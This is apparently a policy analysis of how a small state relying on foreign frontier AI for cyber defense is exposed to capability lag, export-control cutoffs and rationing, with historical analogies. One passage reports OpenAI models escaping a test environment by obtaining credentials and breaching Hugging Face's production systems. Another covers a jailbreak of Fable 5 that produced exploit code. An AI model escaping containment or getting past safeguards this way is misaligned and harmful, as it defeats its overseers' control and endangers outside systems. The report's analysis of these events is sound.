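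A three-month lag may therefore do Carvia no harm in a quarter without a major release, but a great deal of harm just after one. This difference is not visible in the average of 1.5. In the weeks after such a release, Carvia's agency would have to rely on other protections, such as cutting off remote access that nobody needs.

High scores can mislead too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. A lag calculated from the first score alone would reflect skill on old flaws, some of which may have been in the model's training data.

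Nearly all these tests measure attack, but defenders have advantages that partly make up for a weaker model. Carvia's programmers have the population register's source code, its design documents and the right to test it from inside, while an outside attacker often has only a login page. This access helps them defend national code, but not open-source software, which both sides can read.

An attack like The Last Ones also takes many steps, and a defender who notices any one of them can end it. According to the NCSC, the models it tested left plenty of traces and were fairly easy to detect. It is more urgent to know whether the Astra models are as easy to detect. But Carvia has to guard thousands of ways in, and an attacker needs only one. The formula can't show which side's advantage is greater, because neither advantage depends on the model's age.

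### Organizations that cannot keep up

A tool protects a hospital only after the hospital has installed the fixes. If Carvia's tool runs three months behind the frontier and a hospital takes five months to install what it recommends, the hospital's protection is eight months behind. Against criminals seven months behind, the attacker's advantage rises from about 0.6 to 1.1, which gives the criminals the edge. Installing fixes within a month would cut the hospital's lag by four months, one more than replacing the tool with a frontier model would.

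Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), call such places trailing-edge organizations. They run old software, have few security staff and struggle to install updates quickly. Many escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled hacker's time. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by making each extra attack cheap, and that it shortens the time before an attack arrives. Even matching the speed of today's best defenders would not be enough for these organizations, because the time available keeps shrinking.

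Later evidence supports the point about speed. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before the finished update reaches users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, but that hardly mattered because the fixes revealed where the flaws were.

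Attackers are getting cheaper models as well. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes researchers' growing concern about inexpensive models below the frontier. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but a criminal could use it to attempt attacks on about 70 different towns for the price of one attempt with Opus.

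Attackers may not need new flaws at all. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees no increase so far in attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker. He says this is because flaws from years ago still work on enough machines. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise attribute most successful break-ins to basic failings, and the AI-run campaigns they reviewed relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

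If that continues, much of Carvia's risk will not come from the lag in its tools. The agency could spend years negotiating for a one-month lag while its municipalities still ran software from 2023. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, observes that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. A newer model from a provider would not give the hospital the staff it lacks.

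### Which defensive tasks need the best model

Most of a cyber agency's daily work is high-volume and fairly simple. Staff read logs for signs of intrusion, rank patches by urgency, check settings against a standard and sort suspicious email. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists threat detection and system hardening among the jobs AI can speed up. Once a model does such work reliably, a better one adds little, and price matters more. AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking test tasks that both models always solved. The saving on log review could differ, but an agency that has to examine millions of records would probably do better using the cheaper model on all of them than the best model on a few.

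An older model can also help against a newer one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an older model, to help defend itself, The Next Web reports. Because the newer models had already got in, the case suggests that an older model can help contain an intrusion but gives much less reason to think it can prevent one.

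A better model should matter most for finding deep flaws in well-tested software, though Schneier and others doubt that Mythos has this edge. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers can find many of the flaws credited to models like Mythos without such models, and that the security firm Aisle had announced better results than Mythos in several tests. Z.ai's trials of GLM-5.3 with universities and Chinese security firms found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

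The trials show that an open-weight model with expert help can find serious flaws in the most heavily examined software, but they can't show how many it missed. They also aren't a fair rerun of Mythos's searches with a weaker model, which would require giving that model the whole program and the same budget. Pointing it at the faulty lines would remove most of the difficulty. OpenBSD's flaw, for example, survived for 27 years because nobody knew which lines to suspect.

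Carvia needs frontier AI for fewer tasks than the world as a whole does. Fixes for shared software reach Carvia no matter who finds the flaws, so it needs the best model only for code that nobody else runs and for testing its own networks the way a skilled intruder would. Some of that code will be too secret to send to a foreign company. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, most organizations are likely to use frontier firms' tools in the short term, but those with highly classified or extremely sensitive code are an exception. For its own secret code, Carvia would have to run a model at home, and the best open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. At a lag of six months, a neighbor at the frontier has an advantage of between 1.8 and 2.3 over the defenses of Carvia's most secret systems, which is larger than its advantage over the ordinary ones.

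### When a provider holds back its best model

A friendly provider may still be reluctant to share its newest tool with Carvia. The same model could build weapons for Carvia's own hackers, or for anyone who broke into Carvia's agency and used its account. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule this out. A government would hesitate to let a foreign agency use such a model freely.

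A delay also gives the provider's own defenders time. Anthropic's researchers describe Project Glasswing as a head start for trusted defenders before attackers had similar models. A head start is most valuable when few people have the model, so each additional country given access slightly reduces its value to the others. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for a much shorter time, publishing the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

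A provider may supply a weakened version of its current model instead of an older one. OpenAI, for example, makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. If a model refuses to analyze an exploit, it is useless for that job, and an older model that does the work is better. Carvia therefore should not treat such a restriction as a small extra lag. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit, which would be convenient for Carvia's testers but is dangerous when criminals use the model.

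If progress continues at a steady rate, a fixed lag doesn't get worse. If Carvia stays three months behind a frontier attacker, the attacker's advantage is about 1.5 both this year and next. But the exponent also depends on the doubling time, T, so the same lag gives the attacker a larger advantage when progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell from five months to two and a half, the advantage would rise from 1.5 to 2.3, and Carvia would have to cut its lag to six weeks to bring it back to 1.5. A contract that caps the lag in months therefore protects Carvia less well than one that promises, for instance, the previous model as soon as a new one appears.

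The size of the lag also depends on the date it is counted from. A provider might count three months from a model's public release, but its own government and the neighbor's may each have used their companies' models before then. If a model spends two months in private use first, Carvia's three-month tool is five months behind, and the advantage at the faster rate is 2 rather than 1.5.

A three-month lag is tolerable against ordinary crime as long as Carvia's organizations install fixes within a few weeks. Criminals are only four months behind the frontier, so slower installation would use up Carvia's one-month lead. Against the neighbor, a fixed lag is much easier to accept if the provider uses its newest model to find flaws in shared software and sends out the fixes at once, even while it withholds the model itself. The remaining danger is then in Carvia's own code and networks, which its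 staff know better than the attacker does. All of this depends on regular updates, since a tool that stops receiving them falls another month behind every month.

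## How access to shared defenses is withdrawn and what remains

Both updates and the service itself can stop. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from its two newest models, and the company complied the same evening. American customers regained access within three weeks, but the EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months.

### The European Union before the order

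Most of the organizations that got Mythos Preview in April were American. The European Commission, the EU's executive, spent weeks asking for access but still had none by May 11, after four or five meetings with Anthropic. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported that Washington opposed a wider release on security grounds. European banks could not test their defenses against a model that top American banks already had.

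The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* names Britain among the few countries that could evaluate Mythos early. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, thought the reason might be competence, since the UK's AI Security Institute had a record of testing models, while the abilities of the EU's AI Office were unknown. If he is right, a state that can test models itself is more likely to be offered them.

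The EU had another supplier, OpenAI, which in May gave it GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. In early June the EU also reached an agreement with Anthropic for the company to give Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. The same day, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI that lets the US government see certain new models before any other partner. Companies take part voluntarily, but a classified threshold determines which models are covered, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out. An ally therefore can't know in advance which models Washington will want to see first.

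### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. That Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the ban also covered foreign governments and companies.

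Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed on. The shutdown was much wider than the order, and a country like Carvia could lose a service the same way even if no one in Washington had considered it.

A few early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, could still use an older version, Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA lost its access, but the agency can't have used Mythos 5 for long, since Anthropic had released it only three days earlier.

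Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders on June 26, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) described the trusted organizations as American.

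The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Mythos 5 was not restored for everyone, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to restore it to other domestic and international partners.

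### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides trace the order to a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reportedly found, but they disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. By his account, the government used export controls as a last resort.

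Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

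Anthropic has the better case on the technical point because it named the models that could do the same thing, while the government did not publish its evidence. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress toward a much broader jailbreak, so the government had some reason to distrust the safeguards. Politics may also have contributed. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

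A dependent state has less reason to care which account is right, because in both accounts foreign customers had done nothing wrong and ENISA could not have prevented the shutdown with any promise or payment.

### The legal instrument

The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. These rules cover technical information as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which explains why the order reached Anthropic's own staff.

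BIS normally adds a new control by proposing a rule and inviting comments, which takes months. It can instead impose a license requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Rozenshtein finds the legal authority for the order plausible but doubts that it covers everything the order did. When someone in Carvia uses a hosted model, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it. The government could argue that the model's answers are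 themselves controlled technology when they help someone build a cyber weapon. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers but is a weaker basis for blocking every answer to every foreigner.

These doubts did not help anyone on June 12, because Anthropic complied within hours. A court might eventually reject such an order, but Carvia would have no service in the meantime and would be relying on an American company to challenge the US government.

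### Access since July

On July 1 the Commission said it looked forward to more talks about Mythos and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Having two suppliers had left the EU with some access, but both were American, and the White House had also limited OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved US firms. A second supplier under the same government protects a state against one company's failure or change of mind, but much less against a decision by that government.

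Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA finally got Mythos 5 in September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Access also became easier for security teams in general. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its scanning product, Claude Security, in August, and in October it opened applications to its verification program, which includes the newer Mythos 5.1.

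By December, allied governments had very uneven access. Britain's institute was testing OpenAI's newest models with the safeguards off. ENISA could test at least Mythos 5 and Astra, and other agencies could apply to Anthropic, which reviews the most sensitive requests jointly with the US government. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced a separate route for American agencies on November 30, offering vetted public-sector teams Mythos 5.2 in data centers that US citizens operate.

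The 18-day blackout that The Next Web reports for the June shutdown applies to Fable 5. Between June 9 and December 5, an ordinary customer could use Fable 5 on about 90% of days. ENISA waited for Mythos 5 from June 12 until about September 10, so it had access for only about half of the same period. By comparison, Carvia's imported service had to be available during about 78% of attacks to beat a weaker national model. ENISA was somewhat better placed because it could fall back on GPT-5.5-Cyber.

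### What each form of supply leaves behind

How much a withdrawal hurts depends mostly on what the state received before it.

| What the provider supplied | The day after withdrawal | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and fixes | Installed fixes still work | They still work, but newer software has new flaws |
| A hosted service | It has stopped | It is still off, unless the provider restores it |
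| The model's weights | The model runs as before | The model runs as before but is a year further behind |

Fixes are the shared defense least affected when access is withdrawn, and new ones for shared software remain available. In June, European users of open-source software could still install any fixes that American defenders produced with Mythos Preview.

When a hosted service ends, the customer keeps any results it has saved. Carvia could lose reports that exist only in the provider's system, along with the model. Copying every report to its agency's own computers each night would cost almost nothing, and the agency's programmers could then work through the list of known flaws for months after the service ends.

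Losing access does the most harm during an attack. A list of last month's flaws is little help to staff who need to analyze unfamiliar malware that evening. If the agency has let its own analysts go because the model was better, it has nobody to do the work by hand.

### How held weights age

If the provider had given Carvia the model's weights when they were three months behind the frontier and then ended all updates, Carvia's lag after t months would be 3 + t months. The attacker's advantage would then be 2^((3 + t − a)/T), where a is again the attacker's lag and T is the doubling time.

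| Months since the last update | Carvia's lag | Attacker at the frontier (T = 7 / T = 5) | Attacker 7 months behind (T = 7 / T = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 1.35 / 1.5 | 0.67 / 0.57 |
| 4 | 7 months | 2.0 / 2.6 | 1 / 1 |
| 12 | 15 months | 4.4 / 8 | 2.2 / 3.0 |

Criminals using an open-weight model seven months behind the frontier catch up with Carvia after four months, whatever the doubling time. If open models are only four months behind, as they are on some measures, criminals catch up after one month. After a year, a neighbor at the frontier has 4.4 times Carvia's capability at the slower doubling rate and eight times at the faster one.

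Carvia could switch to an open-weight model, though, once one is as good as its old model. Its lag would then stay at about seven months, and the neighbor's advantage would stay at 2 to 2.6. Carvia would have no lead over criminals, who can download the same model, but it would be far better off than with weights a year out of date. This works only as long as developers, most of them Chinese, keep publishing strong models.

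The June shutdown would have done almost no harm if Carvia's agency had held weights. The agency could have kept working as usual, and over 18 days without updates, the advantage of an attacker at the frontier would have risen from about 1.5 to 1.6 at the faster rate.

Providers have good reasons not to hand over a model's weights, because they can't switch off a copy in another country and anyone who steals it gets a model that can attack as well as defend. The recipient also needs chips to run the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand have needed an American license since November 19, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. Such a rule doesn't stop chips already running in those countries, but it could make it hard to replace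 them or run a larger model.

### GPS and Galileo

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, was an earlier case of a state sharing a service and keeping the best version for itself. From 1990 the US military added errors of up to about 100 meters to the civilian signal, which anyone can receive for free, while its own forces used an accurate coded signal. It turned the errors off during the Gulf War because American troops were short of military receivers and were using civilian ones.

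President Clinton ended the policy of deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in May 2000. By then it no longer achieved much, because ground stations at precisely known positions could measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard itself ran such stations. Clinton also announced that the US could now deny GPS to a single region, so it still had a way to withhold the service.

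In 1999, the European Commission proposed Galileo, a European satellite navigation system, partly because a foreign military controlled GPS. The Pentagon lobbied against it. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 16 years after the US stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. By then, Europe had spent about 10 billion euros on the system.

Galileo still made Europe safer, mainly because receivers use both Galileo and GPS. When a fault took Galileo down for about a week in July 2019, phones kept working with GPS. But for a country outside the region, a regional system is still under someone else's control. Britain helped build Galileo, lost its place in the encrypted government service when it left the EU, and in 2020 dropped plans for its own system.

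Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is a poor guide to what a national AI model could achieve. Europe could be more than 20 years behind GPS because a navigation system accurate to a few meters stays useful for decades, so the delay matters little once the system is running. If the frontier's cyber capability doubles every five months, a national model that came out 20 months behind the frontier would have a sixteenth of that capability.

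### The week without American intelligence

In March 2025, while Ukraine was at war, the US suspended military aid to it and then stopped sharing intelligence, after President Trump and President Zelensky quarreled in front of cameras at the White House on February 28. The CIA's director confirmed the intelligence cutoff on March 5. The satellite company Maxar blocked Ukrainian accounts from images that the US government had paid for. On March 11 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the US resumed both aid and intelligence sharing the same day.

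Ukraine had used American intelligence to aim long-range rockets and to get early warning of missile launches. One Ukrainian officer told *Time* magazine that the pause in intelligence sharing had caused hundreds of deaths. That week Russian troops broke through in Kursk, a Russian region where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024, and they soon retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held there.

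It is hard to say how much of this the pause caused, though it probably worsened a position that was already bad. Russian drones had been attacking the main Ukrainian supply road for weeks, and the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the fighting daily, considered a direct link unclear. France continued to supply its own intelligence, but it has far fewer satellites.

For Carvia, how the pause ended may matter more than its military effect. The US got a concession from Ukraine within a week, while Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026 had nothing to concede because Washington's dispute was with the company. Carvia could face either situation, and if it were in Ukraine's position, it could restore access by conceding.

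Intelligence also goes out of date faster than software fixes. The position of a Russian unit may be useless after a few hours, whereas a fix is good for years, so a week without new fixes would have harmed Ukraine much less than a week without new images. But Ukraine's pause and the June shutdown were both in the news within hours, so a hostile neighbor would know when Carvia's defenses were weaker and could attack then.

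### Cutting off and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a general theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny other countries access (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

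Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between most of the world's banks. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained data from SWIFT to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to get paid for its oil.

A hosted model can serve both as a chokepoint and as a way to watch its users. The events of June 2026 were a clear case of the chokepoint effect. Watching is possible because Carvia would have to send the provider the code of its population register, and the model's replies would list the code's flaws. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and American law allows the government to demand data that companies hold. Since June, Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about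 significant misuse and to give it threat reports before publishing them.

Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed extensive American spying on allied governments. None of this shows that American agencies use Claude to study flaws in their allies' software, but a careful Carvian agency would assume that they could. This gives it another reason to scan its most secret code only with a model it runs at home.

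The power to withdraw service also conflicts with the power to monitor customers. A provider that cuts Carvia off can no longer see what Carvia is doing, and each cutoff encourages other customers to leave. A government that values the information therefore has a reason to keep the service running, which should make withdrawal less likely, though this would reassure few defense ministries.

A chokepoint gives less leverage when good alternatives exist. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model anyone could download and run. They also cite a Japanese lab that advertised its model as free of export-control risk. They treat these releases as responses to the order, but only the marketing could have been, because no lab can train such a model overnight.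 Still, a state without Mythos can run an open model that is four to seven months behind the frontier, while Iran's banks had no good substitute for SWIFT. The chokepoint is strongest for a country like Carvia, which needs those months because it faces a neighbor with frontier AI.

### Whether June 2026 was an exception

There are some reasons to think the shutdown was a one-off. It lasted 18 days and grew out of an unusually bitter quarrel between one company and the administration. The government also wanted it over quickly, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic has since agreed to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so officials are less likely to learn of a jailbreak three days after a release. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.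 Many more defenders, including ENISA, have Mythos now than before the order.

But Axios notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access again when it sees fit, and an "is informed" letter needs no vote or public notice. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on other companies' models. By the end of the month it had restricted the rollout of GPT-5.6, though not through a public export order. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so the quarrel with Anthropic can't fully explain the restrictions. According to RUSI's commentary, the June 2 executive order and the shutdown are both part of a lasting shift in which Washington treats access to frontier models as a national security matter.

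The November chip rule is weaker evidence for such a shift than it might seem. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, and its main target is China. The rule does not restrict the use of American models, but five countries that had no dispute with Washington now need licenses for advanced chips because of what others might do with them.

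Another interruption seems more likely than not over the next few years, because models are becoming more capable of attack and the government has learned that one letter is enough to cause one. It would probably be short for Americans. Foreign governments would probably wait longer, since under the June order the US government cleared American defenders first, and ENISA waited more than two months after the controls ended.

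## How a provider rations defenses when it is under attack itself

Carvia could also lose its defenses without a quarrel like the one that led to the June shutdown. Computing time, vaccines and security experts are limited, and an event that makes Carvia need more of them often makes the provider need more too. WannaCry hit about 150 countries in 2017, and a new flu strain can spread around the world in weeks. If the provider's hospitals are under attack, its government will almost certainly protect them first.

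### How a small rise in demand at home can leave allies with nothing

Suppose the provider has 100 units of capacity for defensive work, such as computing time on its best model. In calm times its own organizations use 60 units and its allies use 30, which leaves 10 unused. If the provider always serves its own organizations first, allies can use only what is left. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens in three kinds of attack.

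| Situation | Home demand | Allied demand | Available to allies | Allied demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60 | 30 | 40 | All |
| Attack on the allies only | 60 | 55 | 40 | 73% |
| Moderate attack on everyone | 80 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Severe attack on everyone | 110 | 55 | 0 | None |

In the moderate attack, home demand rises by a third, but the amount available to allies falls by half. In the severe attack, the provider is only 10 units short of meeting home demand, and the allies get nothing.

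If the provider instead divided its capacity in proportion to demand, the allies would get 33 units in the severe attack, more than they used in calm times. So they go without because the provider serves them last, not just because capacity is short. But proportional sharing would leave the provider's own organizations with 67 units when they need 110, and few governments would accept that.

The example is too pessimistic about computing time. An AI company also serves ordinary customers, and in an emergency it could give their share to defenders much faster than a vaccine maker could build a new production line. Experts are harder to find at short notice. In Project Glasswing, the slowest step was checking and patching flaws, which depends heavily on skilled people. If Carvia buys a managed service, the security firm's staff may be busy in a crisis with clients in their own country.

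### The dispute over Mythos in April 2026

The US government has already worried about running short of capacity for Mythos. In late April 2026, Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organizations to about 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials were concerned about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use. The National Security Agency was already using the model.

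David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The company had signed new supply deals, but the extra capacity would take time to come online. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

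Without figures for how much computing power Mythos uses, outsiders can't tell who was right. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed adding. That gives Anthropic's answer some support, although new capacity may have arrived in the meantime. Security may also have been the more important reason for the White House's objection, since unauthorized users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. But it is worrying for Carvia that officials were ready to hold back other users merely because they feared a shortage.

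### Flu vaccine in 2009

Vaccines provide the best record of how governments act in a real shortage. The first cases of a new H1N1 flu appeared in Mexico and California in April 2009, and the first vaccine was available in October. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) reports that developed countries had by then ordered virtually all the doses manufacturers could produce. The US eventually ordered 250 million doses for about 300 million people, and Canada ordered 50 million for 33 million, according to *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries* (Kumar, Quinn and colleagues, 2012).

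On September 17, the US promised to donate 10% of its vaccine to the World Health Organization (WHO) for poorer countries. Production problems then caused a shortage, and on October 28 Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius said the donation would have to wait until all at-risk Americans had access. The US had 25 million doses ready to ship by January 11, 2010, after 61 million Americans had received the vaccine. The first donated doses to reach a developing country arrived in Mongolia that month, about three months after vaccine became available in the US and France.

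Early in the 2009 pandemic, Mexico and other affected countries shared the virus samples that made the vaccine possible, without asking for anything in return. Yet Mexico's first vaccine shipment came only in late December, according to *Mexico: Lessons learned from the 2009 pandemic*. Donors pledged 200 million doses to the WHO, but by October 2010 it had delivered only about 78 million, to 77 countries, according to *PIPDeploy*.

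Some rich countries had far more vaccine than they needed. France bought 94 million doses, but only about five million people there accepted one. But a government can't know that a dose is spare until the danger has passed. One day after declaring its second wave over, Canada announced that it would donate five million doses.

The American public may have been more generous than its government. In a survey by Kumar and colleagues, about 77% of respondents thought the US should donate at least 10% of its vaccine. Among those who supported any donation, 45% wanted at-risk people in poor countries to get doses at the same time as at-risk Americans. But the survey began in late January 2010, when the shortage had eased and Americans had much less to lose by sharing than in October.

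Fidler points out that governments agreed to donate vaccine only after learning that the virus was mild and that adults needed one dose instead of two, which doubled the supply. He expects governments to guard their vaccine even more closely in a severe pandemic.

### Export limits in 2021

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many poorer countries relied on one company, the Serum Institute of India, for vaccines. AstraZeneca had licensed it to make a billion doses for low- and middle-income countries. *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* reports that a fire damaged one of the institute's facilities in January 2021, and that output ran at about 60 million doses a month instead of the expected 100 million.

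A severe second wave of COVID-19 hit India in early April. *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Policies in Italy, India, and South Africa* reports that India banned vaccine exports in the middle of that month, after sending about 66 million doses to nearly 100 countries. The restrictions affected vaccination in more than 70 countries, according to *“You Shall Not Pass” without a Jab*. India did not resume deliveries to COVAX, the international program that bought vaccine for poorer countries, until November.

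India had been exporting nearly two-thirds of the vaccine it made, so it is hard to attribute the ban to selfishness. Richer governments also put themselves first. A December 2020 US executive order gave Americans priority for vaccine made in the US, and Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

### Air-defense weapons in 2025 and 2026

Weapons that shoot down drones and missiles have also been scarce. In May 2025, the Pentagon told Congress that it was sending US Air Force units in the Middle East anti-drone fuzes originally allocated to Ukraine, Bertrand reported in *Pentagon diverting key anti-drone technology from Ukraine to US forces*. The fuzes help small guided rockets bring down drones. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that such systems would go to "our troops and our bases and our places first", according to TWZ's *Counter-Drone Weapons Diverted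 From Ukraine To Middle East Amid Rising Tensions*.

The US war with Iran in 2026 caused a much larger shortage. In its first month, American forces fired more than 1,000 interceptors from their Patriot and THAAD missile-defense systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and replacing munitions can take up to two years. Anadolu's *US warns allies of weapons delivery delays* (2026) reported that by September the US had used an estimated half or more of its advanced Patriot missiles and was warning allies to expect delays of up to five years for key weapons. Patriot interceptors that Poland had under contract would also arrive late, according to Reuters' *Patriot interceptor deliveries to Poland will be delayed, top general says* (2026). In October President Trump said the US had paused munitions sales to allies until it refilled its own stocks, according to the Russian state newspaper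 Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Трамп назвал условие, при котором возобновит продажу боеприпасов союзникам* (2026).

American forces in Europe were short of Patriot missiles too. A US defense official said those forces would have "very limited" ability to stop even a single ballistic missile strike there (Burrows and Finley, 2026, *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are 'beyond critical'*).

It is less clear why Ukraine's interceptors were delayed. In November about 60 Patriot interceptors that its allies had paid for were still waiting for Pentagon approval, according to i24NEWS's *Hegseth stalls delivery of 60 Patriot interceptors bought by Ukraine's allies* (2026). Ukraine had received about 12 interceptors a month from the US that year, while Russia fired about 150 ballistic missiles a month. In September the US ambassador to NATO had blamed delays on a lack of production capacity, according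 to RBC-Ukraine's *Patriot missiles for Ukraine delayed, US ambassador to NATO reveals why* (2026). Officials in Kyiv, however, fear that Washington is using the missiles to force a quick peace deal.

Production capacity can't fully explain the wait, because some of the 60 missiles were already in European arsenals. But Washington may want those missiles to stay there while NATO's stocks are low. A state waiting for supplies often can't tell whether the provider is rationing them or withholding them to apply pressure, and a provider that wants a concession can blame the shortage.

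### What can run out and what cannot

An hour of computing time that goes to an American hospital is not available to a Carvian one. The same is true of a vaccine dose, an interceptor or an expert's working day. Published software fixes and detection methods, such as a description of new malware that antivirus programs can use, don't run out this way.

This makes rationing less harmful to Carvia than the table suggests. In a severe attack, the provider would use much of its capacity to find and fix flaws in software that Carvia also runs. Carvia might lose the hosted service but still receive more fixes than in a normal month. But it would get no help with the code of its own population register or with removing intruders from its networks.

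A vaccine recipe is easy to copy but useless without a factory and people who know how to run it. In 2021 the country with the factory decided who got doses first. Even Britain, where Oxford researchers had developed the AstraZeneca vaccine, had to wait for about five million doses from the Serum Institute in India. An AI model's weights are like the recipe, and the data center is like the factory. If Carvia ran its copy of a model in a neighboring country's data center, that country's own users could still be served first.

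### Reserved capacity

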